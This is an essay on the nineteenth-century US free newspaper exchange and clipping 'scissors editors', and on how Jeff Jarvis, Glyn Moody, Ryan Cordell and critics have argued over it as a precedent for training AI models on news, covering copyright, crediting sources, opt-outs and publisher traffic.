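# Free newspaper exchange and "scissors editors" as a precedent for training AI on news

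## How newspapers exchanged and reprinted each other's news

From 1792 to 1873, American newspaper printers could mail their papers to one another postage-free. Editors cut out the items they thought worth reprinting from these exchange papers and ran them for their own readers. The custom has come back into discussion because AI companies train their models on news, adjusting a model's parameters on a very large body of text until it can produce new text. In January 2024, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis cited the exchange to a US Senate subcommittee while arguing against new limits on that training. His example combines a postal rule made by Congress with a copying practice that editors developed themselves.

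### The postal rule

Section 21 of Congress's *An Act to Establish the Post-Office and Post Roads*, which set new postal rates from June 1792, provided in a single sentence that a newspaper printer "may send one paper to each and every other printer of newspapers" in the country free of postage, under regulations set by the Postmaster General. Printers did not have to send papers, even to those who had sent them one.

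Under section 22, other newspapers cost one cent to send up to 100 miles and a cent and a half beyond that. Under section 9, a one-sheet letter cost from 6 cents for up to 30 miles to 25 cents for more than 450. Sending a newspaper more than 450 miles therefore cost about a seventeenth as much as sending a one-sheet letter. Congress expected people to abuse the lower rate, so anyone who tucked something else inside a newspaper owed letter postage on the whole packet. Apart from printers, only the President, members of Congress and other federal officials could mail anything free.

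The Act did not mention reprinting or copyright, so it neither gave printers permission to copy nor forbade it. Congress had passed a copyright statute two years earlier, but that statute did not list newspapers among the works it protected. Lawmakers almost certainly knew that printers reprinted news from each other's papers, because the free exchange was already decades old.

Kielbowicz (1995), in *A History of Mail Classification and Its Underlying Policies and Purposes*, traces the free exchange of newspapers to the colonial post. For half a century the colonies had no settled rules for carrying newspapers by mail. Postmasters made their own, and some published newspapers themselves and so had reason to obstruct rivals. In 1758 Benjamin Franklin and William Hunter, two newspaper publishers who had become deputy postmasters general for the colonies, issued a circular that fixed rates for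 newspapers and confirmed an existing custom by which editors exchanged papers free to pass on news. After independence the carriage of newspapers again depended on the discretion of the Postmaster General and his deputies, and riders often carried them in their own saddlebags, outside the official mail. In 1792 Congress gave printers a legal right to the free exchange they had long enjoyed as a favour.

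Congress kept newspaper postage low for political reasons. Federalists thought that circulating news would strengthen the national government, while their Jeffersonian opponents hoped that cheap postage would carry reports of Federalist abuses to voters. According to Kielbowicz, the free exchange of newspapers between editors had much the same purpose. Magazines at first received neither the low rates nor the free exchange, and in 1832 Boston's magazine publishers were still complaining to Congress that newspaper editors could exchange copies free and they could not.

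Section 30 of the 1792 Act limited it to two years. Congress passed a successor in 1794, which also cut the rate for newspapers sent within a state to one cent at any distance, according to the US Postal Service's *Postage Rates for Periodicals*. The printers' free exchange privilege survived this and later revisions, and it expanded. By the early 1870s it covered magazines and other periodicals of up to sixteen ounces, and the law allowed publishers to interchange single copies "reciprocally", a condition absent from the 1792 provision.

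Free newspaper exchange ended along with almost all other free mail. An Act of 3 March 1873 repealed every law that let matter travel through the mail without postage, including congressmen's letters. *The New Postal Law*, a newspaper notice of the change, warned publishers that all papers would have to pay postage after June. A bill to keep exchanges free had passed the House but failed in the Senate. Nothing in the notice suggests that copying between newspapers was a reason for the change.

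Without free exchange, an editor who received 50 papers a week, or 2,600 a year, would have owed $39 in annual postage if all of them had come more than 100 miles at a cent and a half each. He would probably have had to pay it himself, because postmasters in this period generally collected newspaper postage from the recipient; publishers did not have to prepay until 1875. The University of Illinois Library's *American Newspapers, 1800-1860* (2016) puts the cost of starting a country paper at between $400 and $1,500, so the yearly saving was about 3 to 10 percent of that cost.

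That was a significant sum for an office whose subscribers paid late and sometimes in kind. But most of the discount on postage came from the ordinary newspaper rate, which every subscriber in the country enjoyed. Sending the same 2,600 papers as single letters over the longest distance would have cost $650. The exchange also saved the editor the price of 50 subscriptions, which editors waived for each other without any involvement from Congress.

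Fifty exchange papers a week is a plausible figure for the example. The University of Illinois Library says that country editors received dozens. It also repeats an average of 364 per publisher in 1843, without giving the period. Over a year, that would be only seven a week, so the count probably covers a period closer to a month.

### Inside the newspaper office

A typical country paper before the Civil War was a weekly of four large pages. One person often served as its publisher, editor, reporter and printer, which left little time for reporting. Readers did not expect much reporting, since in a small town they heard the local news by word of mouth long before the paper came out. They paid for news from far away, especially political news, which the editor took from papers in Washington, the state capital and the commercial cities. It might be a month old when he printed it. City dailies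 in turn learned about the frontier from frontier papers, according to *Newspapers for a New Nation*, an encyclopedia article on the period. The exchanges continued after the telegraph arrived. *Newspapers for a New Nation* explains that they were cheaper than the wires and could carry more than short, abbreviated messages.

The fullest account of the work, Hill's *Secrets of the Sanctum* (1875), describes a morning at a later and busier paper, an evening daily in a large city. The editor sits down at eight. An office boy has already unwrapped and piled up the exchange papers, and the outer pages go to press at ten.

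The editor has regular departments to fill ("Accident and Crime", state news, jokes), so he reads only for items that fit them. He either clips an item or rewrites it, whichever is faster. He condenses a long *Reading Eagle* paragraph about a mail train that killed an elderly couple in their wagon into two sentences of his own, keeping the ages, the place and the fact that both were partly deaf. He pastes a *New York Sun* story about a policeman who clubbed passers-by onto a sheet of paper, strikes out most of it and writes in a few words to join the remaining lines. He does the same with a Philadelphia story about a shooting, because pasting the usable lines takes four seconds and writing them out would take half a minute.

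The boy runs each sheet upstairs to the foreman, whose compositors set it in type. The editor corrects a proof if there is time. By half past nine he has gone through thirty-three newspapers and cut thirteen columns to about a sixth of their length.

In the first case the editor took only the facts of a report, and in the second he also took some of its wording. Hill sees little difference between the two. He calls using the *Sun*'s own language a liberty, but excuses it because the *Sun* "will get even with us inside of a week".

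Hill's book appeared two years after free exchange ended, yet the editor he describes still receives papers from all over the country. Hill may have drawn some of this from his earlier years in the trade, but the scene suggests that clipping did not depend on free postage, at least at a city daily that could afford postage.

Editors expected credit from each other but did not always get it, according to the University of Illinois Library. In Hill's office, credit depends on the kind of item. For the column of political opinion, he cuts ten lines from a leading article in the *New York Herald* and writes the paper's name after them for the printer to set in italics. He credits every other paper he quotes there in the same way. The train accident runs with no source, and an item from the *Washington Star* about a man who set his dog on a child mentions only "a Washington paper". The difference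 makes some sense, since readers of a political opinion would want to know whose it was.

When editors did give credit, they usually gave it to a newspaper. Cordell (2015), in *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers*, finds that the source paper's name appeared where a modern reader would expect the author's, and that most of the widely reprinted pieces he studied didn't name an author. Authors' names could also be wrong, and at least one paper credited a popular poem by the Scottish poet Charles Mackay to Lady Flora Hastings. The *Fremont Journal*, a country paper, wrote of a general "reciprocity treaty" among editors, but such an arrangement did not help writers who had no newspaper to exchange. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Copy and Paste Reigned in the Age of Scrapbooking* notes that authors were unhappy to discover, as they often did, that their work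 was being widely used without credit or profit.

### How much editors copied

Measurements of how much of their content newspapers copied are hard to find. The University of Illinois Library says that country papers copied "much" of their news word for word, but gives no percentage. Advertising could fill up to half of a paper, so even an editor who copied all his news might have filled only half his columns with it.

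The best numbers on reprinting measure which texts travelled and how far. They come from Viral Texts, a project that Cordell, a literary scholar, and Smith, a computer scientist, built on the Library of Congress's collection of digitised newspapers. An ordinary search of such a collection finds only what the searcher already knows to look for. The project's software can find reprints without being given a title or an author. It compares the text of the newspapers and groups matching passages into clusters, each of which is in effect a list of the places where one text appeared. According to Bunk, a history website, an early stage of the work covered 41,829 issues of 132 newspapers.

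The software found about 40,000 reprinted texts in papers from before 1861. Most appeared only two or three times, but a sizeable minority reached twenty or more newspapers, typically in several parts of the country. A religious reflection on mortality under titles such as "Eloquent Extract" appeared at least 50 times, and Queen Victoria's telegraph message to President Buchanan at least 49. A recipe for starching linen was the second most reprinted text overall. Recipes, lists, tables and scientific snippets made up 20 to 25 percent of the hundred most reprinted texts, and Cordell counts them separately from news. *Many Facts in Small Compass* (Cordell 2015) gives a total of nearly half a million reprinted texts for the nineteenth century as a whole.

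These counts are minimums because many papers have never been digitised. Reprints in the clusters often credit papers that are missing. The *Nashville Union*, for example, credited the starch recipe to the *Augusta Chronicle*, which was not in the collection. When Cordell searched other archives by hand for the "Eloquent Extract", he found well over a hundred further printings, though some duplicated ones he already had. The counts also depend on the software's settings. If it accepts shorter matching passages, the clusters grow, but so does the number of false matches.

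The method also misses borrowed news that was reworded. Hill's two sentences on the train accident share almost no wording with the *Reading Eagle*, so a program that looks for matching text would probably pass over them. Nor does a shared text prove that one paper took it directly from another, since both may have clipped it from a third. The project's map of shared texts does show a closely connected press, with every group of related papers within three steps of every other, small towns included.

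### When the "scissors editor" appeared

By the 1850s, newspapers were printing jokes in which the editor had his own scissors. A Louisiana editor who took over the *Houma Ceres* in 1856 introduced his scissors to readers as his "principal assistant", and a South Carolina paper ran a joke in 1852 about an editor who had to write an original article because somebody had stolen his scissors.

Larger papers came to give this work to a specialist. The historian Ellen Gruber Garvey, whom Cordell quotes, calls this person the "exchange editor". In Vice's *How Stories Went Viral in Antebellum America*, Cordell describes how the exchange editor went through the bundles as they arrived and filed clippings by length, so that a colleague with a four-inch gap on the page could go to the four-inch drawer. Both are modern accounts of the decades before the Civil War, and neither gives a date for when the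 term came into use.

The term "scissors editor" was in print by November 1874, when a New Zealand newspaper ran the *Globe*'s "Defence of the Scissors Editor". The piece argues that selecting takes more care than writing and better shows an editor's skill. It was itself a clipping, which the *Globe* credited to another paper, the *Exchange*. Several of its sentences match a passage that an American paper, the *Loudon Free Press*, had reprinted in 1852 from the editor of the *National Intelligencer*. The words "scissors editor" appear in the headline and introduction, outside the passage that had circulated since the 1850s, so they may well have been added later.

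Neither name has turned up as a job title in 1792. Congress gave free postage that year to "printers", and in a small office the printer did his own clipping.

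## The case for the precedent

Jarvis brought the newspaper exchange into the argument over AI at a US Senate hearing on 10 January 2024, two weeks after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) lists him as one of four witnesses before the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other three spoke for media businesses. Roger Lynch, head of the magazine company Condé Nast, asked Congress to make AI companies pay for publishers' content. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, wanted AI companies to disclose what they trained on and to negotiate licences. Curtis LeGeyt, head of the National Association of Broadcasters, thought new legislation premature if existing copyright law already covered AI, according to TIME's *Experts Warn Congress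 of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024).

In a column a week later, *Why can't we be more like Norway?* (2024), Jarvis called himself the "odd man out" and complained that the senators and the other witnesses all assumed AI companies should pay for every piece of media content they used.

### Jarvis's history lessons

In his written *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), Jarvis noted that the Copyright Act of 1790 covered only maps, charts and books. He said newspapers were not added to the statute until 1909, and even then people disagreed about whether it should include news articles. He also cited the Post Office Act of 1792, which let newspapers exchange copies free and so enabled "scissors editors" to reprint each other's articles. He said the Act did this with the "explicit intent" of creating a network for news and, through it, a nation. "Explicit"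 is too strong, since the Act did not mention reprinting, but Congress knew that printers reprinted articles from their exchange papers and chose to carry the papers free.

His remaining example was radio. In 1933 newspaper publishers pressed the two national networks, NBC and CBS, into signing the Biltmore Agreement, partly by threatening to stop printing their programme listings. Jarvis gives the terms in a later paper, *Oregon Senate Bill 686* (2025). The networks could broadcast news twice a day for five minutes, without advertising, in thirty-word bulletins that they had to buy from the newspapers' wire services. They had to wait until local papers were off the press, and their commentators could not discuss an event until twelve hours after it happened. CBS disbanded a news operation that had about 1,000 correspondents around the world.

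The agreement soon fell apart. Independent stations had ignored it from the start, and publishers were going into radio themselves. By 1937 newspapers owned 208 of the country's 717 stations. *Harper's* magazine reported that news broadcasts helped to sell papers. Jarvis sees this as a reason to discount what publishers now say about AI, because they had also accused radio of stealing their content, audience and revenue. However, this is only one case, and it ended well for publishers partly because so many of them bought stations.

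### From newsrooms to machines

Journalists still read each other's work, learn from it and reuse the facts in it. Jarvis told the senators that no newspaper or broadcaster could function otherwise. He then asked whether AI should also have "the right to read, the right to learn, the right to use information".

Some people objected that a program has no rights. Jarvis replied in his column that he had been speaking metaphorically, and that a machine no more reads or learns than a broadcast tower votes. He admitted that he had avoided saying Google or Meta has a right to read because it would have caused a public relations problem. He meant that a law requiring AI developers to license everything they use would give them fewer rights than journalists have. This is a better version of the argument because it compares two groups of people who take information from the press and does not depend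 on what happens inside a model.

Jarvis also opposed a compulsory licence for training data, an idea the US Copyright Office had raised. Such a licence would let anyone use a work for a set fee without the owner's consent. None of the other witnesses asked for one either. Coffey (2024), in *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, urged policymakers to leave licensing to the market, where a publisher can refuse or hold out for more. Jarvis thought training should need no licence because he considered it fair use, the US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, judged case by case on four factors. At the hearing he warned that a duty to license all content for all uses could hurt journalists and small open-source developers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024).

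He said publishers who objected to training could already opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated crawlers should leave alone. The opt-out is hard to reconcile with a right to read, which would not normally depend on the publisher's agreement. It fits the history better, because no printer in 1792 had to send his paper to a rival, although a rival who got a copy some other way could still clip it.

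Jarvis called it irresponsible to use the language models of early 2024 where facts matter, because they "have no sense of fact" and only predict words. He cited news companies that had published AI articles full of errors. He recommended uses such as translation, helping people who find writing intimidating, and transcribing a hundred school-board meetings so that a reporter could ask how many boards were discussing book bans.

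This caveat helps his case in one way: if a model can't be trusted with facts, readers have less reason to use it in place of a newspaper, so it does the newspaper less harm. But it also weakens the comparison with the exchange, which carried news to people who would otherwise not have had it, because an unreliable model can't do that.

### A correction, a policy and an analogy

The testimony combines three claims that need different evidence. One corrects the *Times*, which stated in its complaint against OpenAI that "strong copyright protection" had secured the work of news gatherers "since our nation's founding". Jarvis was right that this is wrong for 1790. If the whole correction is sound, Congress chose later to extend copyright to news and could change that choice, so publishers can't appeal to an unbroken tradition. The correction doesn't affect what the current statute protects,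 so the *Times* could still win its case even if it is wrong about the history.

In the Oregon paper, Jarvis suggests that the best guide to what early legislators wanted for news is that they passed the Post Office Act two years after a copyright statute that left newspapers out. Together, the two laws do seem to favor circulation over ownership. The Post Office Act is the stronger evidence because it reflects a decision Congress made, whereas Congress may have left newspapers out of the copyright statute only because nobody had asked to include them.

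The policy claim is that free circulation of news helped to build a national public and would do similar good today. If so, Congress has a reason to favour circulation in new rules, though it would still have to weigh the cost to news producers. The historical evidence for a connected press is fairly good. The Viral Texts project found close links among newspapers, including those in small towns. It is harder to know how much free exchange contributed, because postage was also very cheap for newspapers sent to ordinary subscribers.

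When he turned to the present, Jarvis argued mainly from what the public would lose. He praised Common Crawl, a foundation that has archived about 250 billion web pages and gives them to researchers free, and he was disturbed that the *Times* had demanded the removal of its articles. If all reliable news goes behind paywalls, he asked, what will be left in the open for citizens and machines to learn from, apart from propaganda, spam and lies? His caveat about facts does not undermine this argument, because it matters whether a model was trained on good newspapers even if the model itself would make a poor one.

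Jarvis preferred Norway as an example of a better way. The media company Schibsted asked the country's publishers to contribute their content free to a Norwegian-language model, and a national organisation made a blanket deal that individual companies could leave. As in the newspaper exchange, publishers chose to hand over their work for a common purpose. But the free contributions were for a research phase. Schibsted's chief data and technology officer told Jarvis that the companies would have to work out fair shares of the value once the project became commercial, so Norway is not an example of free commercial training.

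The third claim is that a model training on news is like a journalist reading it. If the analogy holds, there is no principled reason to charge for training while reading remains free. Copyright law gives the analogy some support, because it protects the wording of a report but not the facts. A reporter who learns from a rival paper that the mayor has resigned may report the resignation.

Jarvis's comparison doesn't depend on the free carriage of newspapers under the 1792 Act, because journalists still read each other's work today. Scissors editors are also not a good example of people who only read and learn, since they copied the wording too.

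### If reprinting, then all the more so training

The history better supports a slightly different argument, which Jarvis comes close to making but never quite states. Newspapers tolerated rivals who reprinted their articles word for word. A model that learns from the articles without reprinting them takes less, so anyone who accepts that reprinting should accept training even more readily.

In his column, Jarvis separates training from output. He thinks it fair for a model to learn how the words "White" and "House" go together. He treats an application's quoting from a paywalled article as a separate question, and accepts that publishers may have a point there about access and terms of use. He accused Lynch of conflating the two. The scissors editor in Hill's account printed part of a *New York Sun* story in the *Sun*'s own words. Under Jarvis's distinction, a model that has learned a few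 word patterns from the same story is a much milder case.

The argument depends on the claim that models do not reprint. Cordell, the co-founder of Viral Texts, ran a small test of this in 2023, described in *Towards a Bibliography for AI Systems*. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a biography of the nineteenth-century author Fanny Fern and counted the four-word sequences that it shared with pages on the web. GPT-4's answer had 57 matches with her Wikipedia entry, 27 with Encyclopedia.com and none with a biography from Georgetown University. An answer about the sonnet had 26 matches with Wikipedia and 14 with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

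These overlaps are modest, since four words is a short run and any two accounts of one person's life will share some names, titles and stock phrases. Cordell called the examples "idiosyncratic and partial". But he also explains why a model sometimes copies. It predicts the most likely next words, and when few sources cover a subject, those may be the exact words of an existing text. A local story that only one newspaper reported would be such a subject. The premise therefore seems right for most of what a model learns from the news, and least likely to hold for exclusive reporting.

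The argument also holds only if the old tolerance covered copying in general, not just copying on conditions that AI companies don't meet. Jarvis believes there was only one condition.

### Credit as the price of copying

He named it in April 2024 at ISOJ, an annual conference on online journalism. In the transcript of the panel, *Social media regulation, copyright changes, government subsidies*, he describes the scissors editors and adds, "The only thing you were asked to do was to credit." He repeated the point a year later in the Oregon paper, writing that a newspaper would take offence at being copied only if the copier left out its name.

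At the conference, Jarvis was attacking a California bill that would have made large platforms pay news publishers for links, not for AI training. The Oregon bill was similar. His Oregon paper adapts a report that the California Chamber of Commerce had commissioned from him. By then the exchange had become a general argument against making technology companies pay for news. He was applying it both to links, which send readers to the publisher, and to training, which does not.

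He is roughly right about what editors expected of each other, but too generous about what they did. Hill's editor scrupulously credited political opinion but ran the news of a fatal train accident without naming a source.

If editors really were expected to give credit in return for copying, though, the precedent implies that AI companies should give credit too. Jarvis's idea of "creditright", which he first worked out during a World Economic Forum project in 2012, could provide a way to do so. It would be a right to receive credit for inspiring, making, remixing or promoting a work as part of a creative chain. Contributors might be paid, or the credit might be reward enough. Jarvis described creditright to the senators as "just one idea, intended to spark discussion", and did not explain how it would apply to an AI model.

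A creditright would be easier to apply to some AI products than to others. A system that searches the web while it answers can name the page it used. Cordell's experiment suggests that crediting sources would be hard for a model that answers from training alone. He thought that comparisons like his could establish only probabilities about a model's sources. Still, a creditright for AI would bring Jarvis's position closer to the custom he admires than a right to learn alone does.

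### Moody, Cordell and Wright

Other writers have since made the same comparison, for different purposes. In July 2024 the technology writer Glyn Moody used it much as Jarvis had, in Techdirt's *Sharing Material Used To Be The Norm For Newspapers*. He adds that because newspapers shared material, each paid only part of the cost of producing it, so the country could support many titles and readers got a richer supply of news. He thinks the present "copyright panic" over language models arose partly because people have forgotten this, and concludes that sharing is still the right thing to do.

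Moody goes too far when he writes that newspaper material was "explicitly" outside copyright, because the 1790 Act did not list it. His economic point is good, but it explains only why copying suited newspapers that all copied from one another. He would need a further argument to show that copying by a software company also suits newspapers.

Most of Moody's history comes from a lecture by Cordell, who was more careful about the comparison with AI. In the passage that Moody quotes, Cordell calls the exchanges "a massive system for recycling and remediating culture", but declines to claim them as a "precise analogue" for AI or large language models. He is struck by how often people explain the new technology by comparing it to older media. He had taken the same position in his 2023 talk, where he called language models "pastiche engines" and wrote that newspaper reprinting was "not identical"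 to what they do with text, though the practices shared "a family resemblance". He found the resemblance useful as a method, because software that detects reprints in old newspapers might also help to work out what a company had trained its model on, but he did not offer it as a reason to allow the training.

Alex Wright, who has written a history of early American newspapers, draws a warning from the comparison. In *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, he likens the exchanges to an analogue language model that took in scraps, reworked them and recirculated them. One of his examples is an 1835 hoax in which the *New York Sun* reported bat-winged humanoids on the moon. Papers across the country reprinted the story, most of them without attribution. Wright thinks that the recycled filler of the period was mostly harmless and that readers enjoyed it. But the exchanges spread invented reports as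 well as useful ones, and editors usually didn't check the stories they clipped.

Wright turned to policy in June 2026 with *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future*, published in CJR. He credits the 1792 Post Office Act and loose copyright with letting newspapers reprint each other "without fear of legal reprisal", and describes AI training as a "higher-stakes version of the same dynamic", often carried out without consent or compensation. He accepts most of Jarvis's history but still wants new legal frameworks for AI. He also asks what a modern counterpart to the Act would look like if it treated news as a public good, and suggests tax incentives and support for public and nonprofit media.

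## The case against the precedent

Critics have rarely addressed the newspaper exchange specifically. Among published writers, Wright comes closest. The publishers' representatives who testified beside Jarvis in 2024 argued against unpaid AI training in general, as did A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, in a 2026 speech. None of them was replying to Jarvis's account of the history, but their complaints are still relevant to it because most concern conditions that newspaper editors did not face.

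### What printers got back

An editor who clipped from the *New York Sun* could expect the *Sun* to clip from him, whereas AI companies take news and report none of their own. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to a congress of news publishers in Marseille, Sulzberger said he would welcome tech companies as competitors if they sent out their own reporters, but that they have never seriously tried. He thinks publishers had a better bargain with search engines and social networks, which took most of the advertising money but sent readers in return.

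The two practices also differ in who pays for delivery. The Post Office carried exchange papers at its own expense, whereas publishers pay for the servers that deliver pages to AI companies' crawlers. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a 2025 post by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favours an open internet, cites figures from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites. TollBit reported that traffic from AI bots to its customers' sites grew 87 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

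One defence of the precedent is that the exchange was never strictly reciprocal. The 1792 Act did not oblige a printer to send a paper back, and a country weekly probably gave the Washington papers much less than it took. AI companies also give publishers useful software. Sulzberger says his newsroom uses AI in reporting, editing and distribution. *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman* (2026) mentions that OpenAI is helping to train newsrooms to use AI to reach new audiences.

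A publisher can buy AI software on the same terms as everybody else, whether or not the model was trained on its articles, whereas a printer who stopped sending papers risked no longer receiving any. A company that let anyone run and adapt its model for free would come closer to the old bargain, and Jarvis asked the senators to support open-source development. But the lack of reciprocity remains a valid objection to applying the precedent to closed commercial models.

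### Whether publishers can refuse

Printers chose to mail their papers, but many publishers have tried to keep AI crawlers out. In *Questions for the Record*, her written answers to Senator Josh Hawley after the hearing, Coffey says that at least 250 top websites blocked OpenAI's crawler within three weeks in September 2023.

Jarvis answers that robots.txt already lets publishers opt out. Coffey calls such opt-outs "blunt and flawed instruments", because developers don't have to comply with them and scrapers don't have to identify themselves truthfully. They also came too late for articles that companies had already used. Lynch told the senators that opt-outs would stop only new competitors from training, the Missoula Current reported.

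Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism & Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, would object even if every crawler obeyed. In *Submission for the Record from Dr. Courtney Radsch* (2024), she argues that removing journalism from training data makes AI systems less reliable, which harms the public. She wants companies to license or pay for what they use. Jarvis shares her worry but wants to keep journalism open.

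Sulzberger cites a study, which he does not name, in which about 30 percent of scrapes by AI bots broke explicit restrictions, including paywalls. The figure suggests that a great deal of scraping goes against publishers' stated wishes. It can't show how many scrapes robots.txt prevented, because a crawler that obeys the file doesn't scrape the page and so isn't counted.

TollBit's data support the same conclusion. Some of its customers used robots.txt to disallow retrieval bots, which fetch pages live to help answer a user's question, but the AI apps kept sending those sites as many visitors as before. Public Knowledge concludes that the bots were still crawling. This is probably right, although Public Knowledge also notes that AI firms may get the pages from outside scrapers, search engines' stored copies or the Internet Archive. Some publishers have blocked the Internet Archive for this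 reason, so historians and ordinary readers also lose access to those pages there.

AI search is harder still to refuse. Condé Nast blocks Google's AI training crawler on all its sites, according to Lynch's *Questions for the Record* (2024). Its articles, including paywalled ones, may still appear in Google's AI answers because Google combines search results with generated text. To keep them out, the company would have to leave Google search and lose the readers who find it there. Coffey called this a "Hobson's choice" in her testimony. In 2025 Public Knowledge described the same difficulty with Microsoft's and Apple's AI tools.

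An eighteenth-century printer could drop one exchange partner without losing his subscribers, and a rival who still wanted to clip his paper would at least have had to buy a copy. Robots.txt gives publishers less control than that, so the reply that they can use it to opt out is only partly right. It offers some protection from future training by companies that respect it, but very little from AI search.

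### Who loses readers

The most direct objection to the newspaper analogy comes from a reader named Peter, who called Moody's Techdirt article "true but misleading" in a comment. Regional papers sold in their own regions, he wrote, so a paper that copied from New York took no sales from the New York paper, and everybody's product improved. He argued that the internet ended this by letting large papers such as the *New York Times* sell everywhere while regional reporters still did regional work. His complaint is about national newspapers, but it applies at least as well to an AI service that anyone can use anywhere.

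Coffey made the corresponding charge against AI in her testimony, saying that its answers compete with the original articles for the same audience and serve the same purpose. She also told the senators that 65 percent of users never click through to a publisher's site, as The Decoder's *AI in journalism* reported. That figure appears to come from an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited in her written answers, which found that 64.82 percent of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click to another site. The analysis covered searches of every kind, made two years before ChatGPT was released. It is good evidence that publishers had a problem before generative AI, but it can't measure how much AI added to that problem.

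Public Knowledge reports consumer research from 2025 in which Google users who saw an AI summary were half as likely to click through to other websites as users who saw ordinary results. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. Over an eight-week period, median traffic from Google search to 19 members of the publishers' association Digital Content Next was 10 percent lower than a year earlier; for news brands, it was 7 percent lower. AI apps did not make up the loss, since they supplied only 0.04 percent of the visitors that outside sites sent to TollBit's customers in early 2025.

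Publishers' longer-term losses are much larger. Waldman told the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 that the *Washington Post*'s search traffic had halved in three years. Sulzberger said that the largest newspapers tracked by the measurement company Comscore had lost, on average, more than 45 percent of their traffic in four years.

AI probably doesn't explain all of that. A yearly fall of 7 percent over four years would total about 25 percent, and only of the visitors who came from Google. Facebook also cut back on news in 2023, and some publishers then lost more than 80 percent of the visitors it had sent them, according to Lynch. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was stable. The comparison of searches with and without a summary isolates the effect of AI best, but some people who got a summary may have asked a question that needed no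 click.

Jarvis's best reply is that most of this harm comes from AI search and could continue even if companies stopped training on news. A model trained months ago has no information about this morning's events, so its operator has to fetch today's articles. In early 2025, retrieval bots already visited TollBit's customers more often than training bots did. Public Knowledge makes a similar distinction, considering training generally fair use while acknowledging that AI products pose a real economic risk to publishers.

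This works well for breaking news but less well for recipes and product rankings, which stay useful long enough for a model to reproduce them from training alone. Lynch, whose company, Condé Nast, publishes *Bon Appétit* and *Wired*, said that AI tools had repeated the company's content word for word and misstated its brands' recommendations.

### Credit

Broadcasters made the hearing's most concrete complaints about credit. *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt* (2024) describes three cases. A television station in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, found its stories and graphics in an AI news app, often with no mention of the station. A broadcaster in Southern California found an AI tool answering questions from its stories without naming the broadcaster or linking to it. A well-known AI system, asked for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, returned stories copied almost word for word from the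 website of the local station WTAP.

The Parkersburg case looks very much like scissors editing, and Jarvis's distinction between learning and reprinting doesn't cover it. But all three cases concern what a system published, and they don't establish whether it had trained on the stories or fetched them when asked.

Sulzberger cites another unnamed study, in which OpenAI credited in only 1 percent of responses the news organisations that had unearthed the information. The rate probably depends on whether the system was searching the web. Lynch complained that AI systems also attribute false statements to his magazines, which may hurt a publisher more than getting no credit.

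Newspaper editors were also careless about credit, so AI companies aren't the first to fall short of the custom. The better reply is that the companies can improve. Coffey asked for AI summaries to link to their sources, and Radsch asked for "nutrition labels" listing what went into a model. Companies could provide a label even where a model can't trace a particular answer to its sources.

Credit, however, would be worth less now than it was then. An editor whose paper was credited in fifty others gained some reputation and kept his local subscribers. An online publisher that depends on advertising earns nothing from a mention unless the reader follows the link, and readers of AI summaries almost never do. Even if AI companies always credited their sources, as the old custom required, most of the publishers' complaint would remain.

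### Thousands of papers and a few companies

Hill's editor went through thirty-three newspapers in a morning. In 2025 the *Times* alone published nearly half a million articles, photographs, videos and podcasts, at a cost of more than $2 billion by Sulzberger's account. An AI company can copy an archive of that size without anyone reading it. The exchange also spread its benefits over thousands of small offices, none of which could dominate the rest, whereas Sulzberger puts the combined value of the six leading AI companies at $11 trillion.

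That gap affects publishers' ability to bargain. Coffey testified that two platforms sent her members more than 70 percent of their visitors from other sites, and Lynch feared that a company might retaliate if he failed to reach a deal with it. Lawsuits are slow and expensive. The *Times* had spent over $20 million on its own litigation in two and a half years. Lynch warned that many media companies could go out of business before the courts finished (Tobitt, 2024, *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate*). Waldman adds that AI companies have signed deals with some major publishers but left out thousands of small, independent ones.

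Jarvis, however, told the senators that extending copyright to cover AI would disadvantage "new and small competitors", because established companies can afford licences. Lynch's remark about opt-outs supports him, since any new barrier protects the companies that trained before it existed. Radsch, by contrast, thinks that free use of other people's content helps the largest companies most, because they already own the computing power and the products to put a model in.

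Both effects are real, and the size of the payments helps show which one matters more to each party. Private investment in AI in the United States came to nearly $350 billion in 2025. Sulzberger estimates, from the few deals whose size has been reported, that less than half of 1 percent of that goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. That would be at most about $1.75 billion. The largest companies could pay several times as much, but a university laboratory might not be able to afford even a small fraction of it.

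Jarvis is therefore right to worry about a duty that applies to everyone equally. But lawmakers could exempt small and non-commercial developers. The exchange gives them some reason to do so, because those developers are the closest equivalent in AI to country printers, though it gives much less reason to exempt the largest developers.

### What the Act left alone

Jarvis draws a lesson about copying from a law about postage. Congress could have charged printers full postage without stopping them from reprinting each other's news, or protected news by copyright in 1793 and still carried exchange papers free. A close modern equivalent of the exchange provision would pay for the delivery of news between publishers but would not address whether AI may be trained on it.

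Only newspaper printers could exchange papers by mail for free, so an AI company would have to show that it is more like a newspaper office than like the other businesses that Congress still charged postage.

In reply, Jarvis can point out that Congress knew about the reprinting and carried the papers anyway. That is decent evidence that Congress approved of newspapers copying from each other. But to extend that approval to software companies, he has to rely on their similarity to those newspapers, which the objections about reciprocity, readers and size put in doubt.

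### Cheap postage as a public subsidy

The Act is also a precedent for a quite different policy, public subsidy of the press. Steve Waldman, the president of Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for public policies to support local journalism, spoke before Jarvis on the 2024 ISOJ panel. He cited the low postage on newspapers as proof that American governments have supported the press from the start. He noted that James Madison, who drafted the First Amendment, also argued for the subsidy, so its supporters evidently thought public money was compatible with a free press. Waldman said the subsidy would be worth about $40 billion a year in modern dollars, "about the size of the NASA budget".

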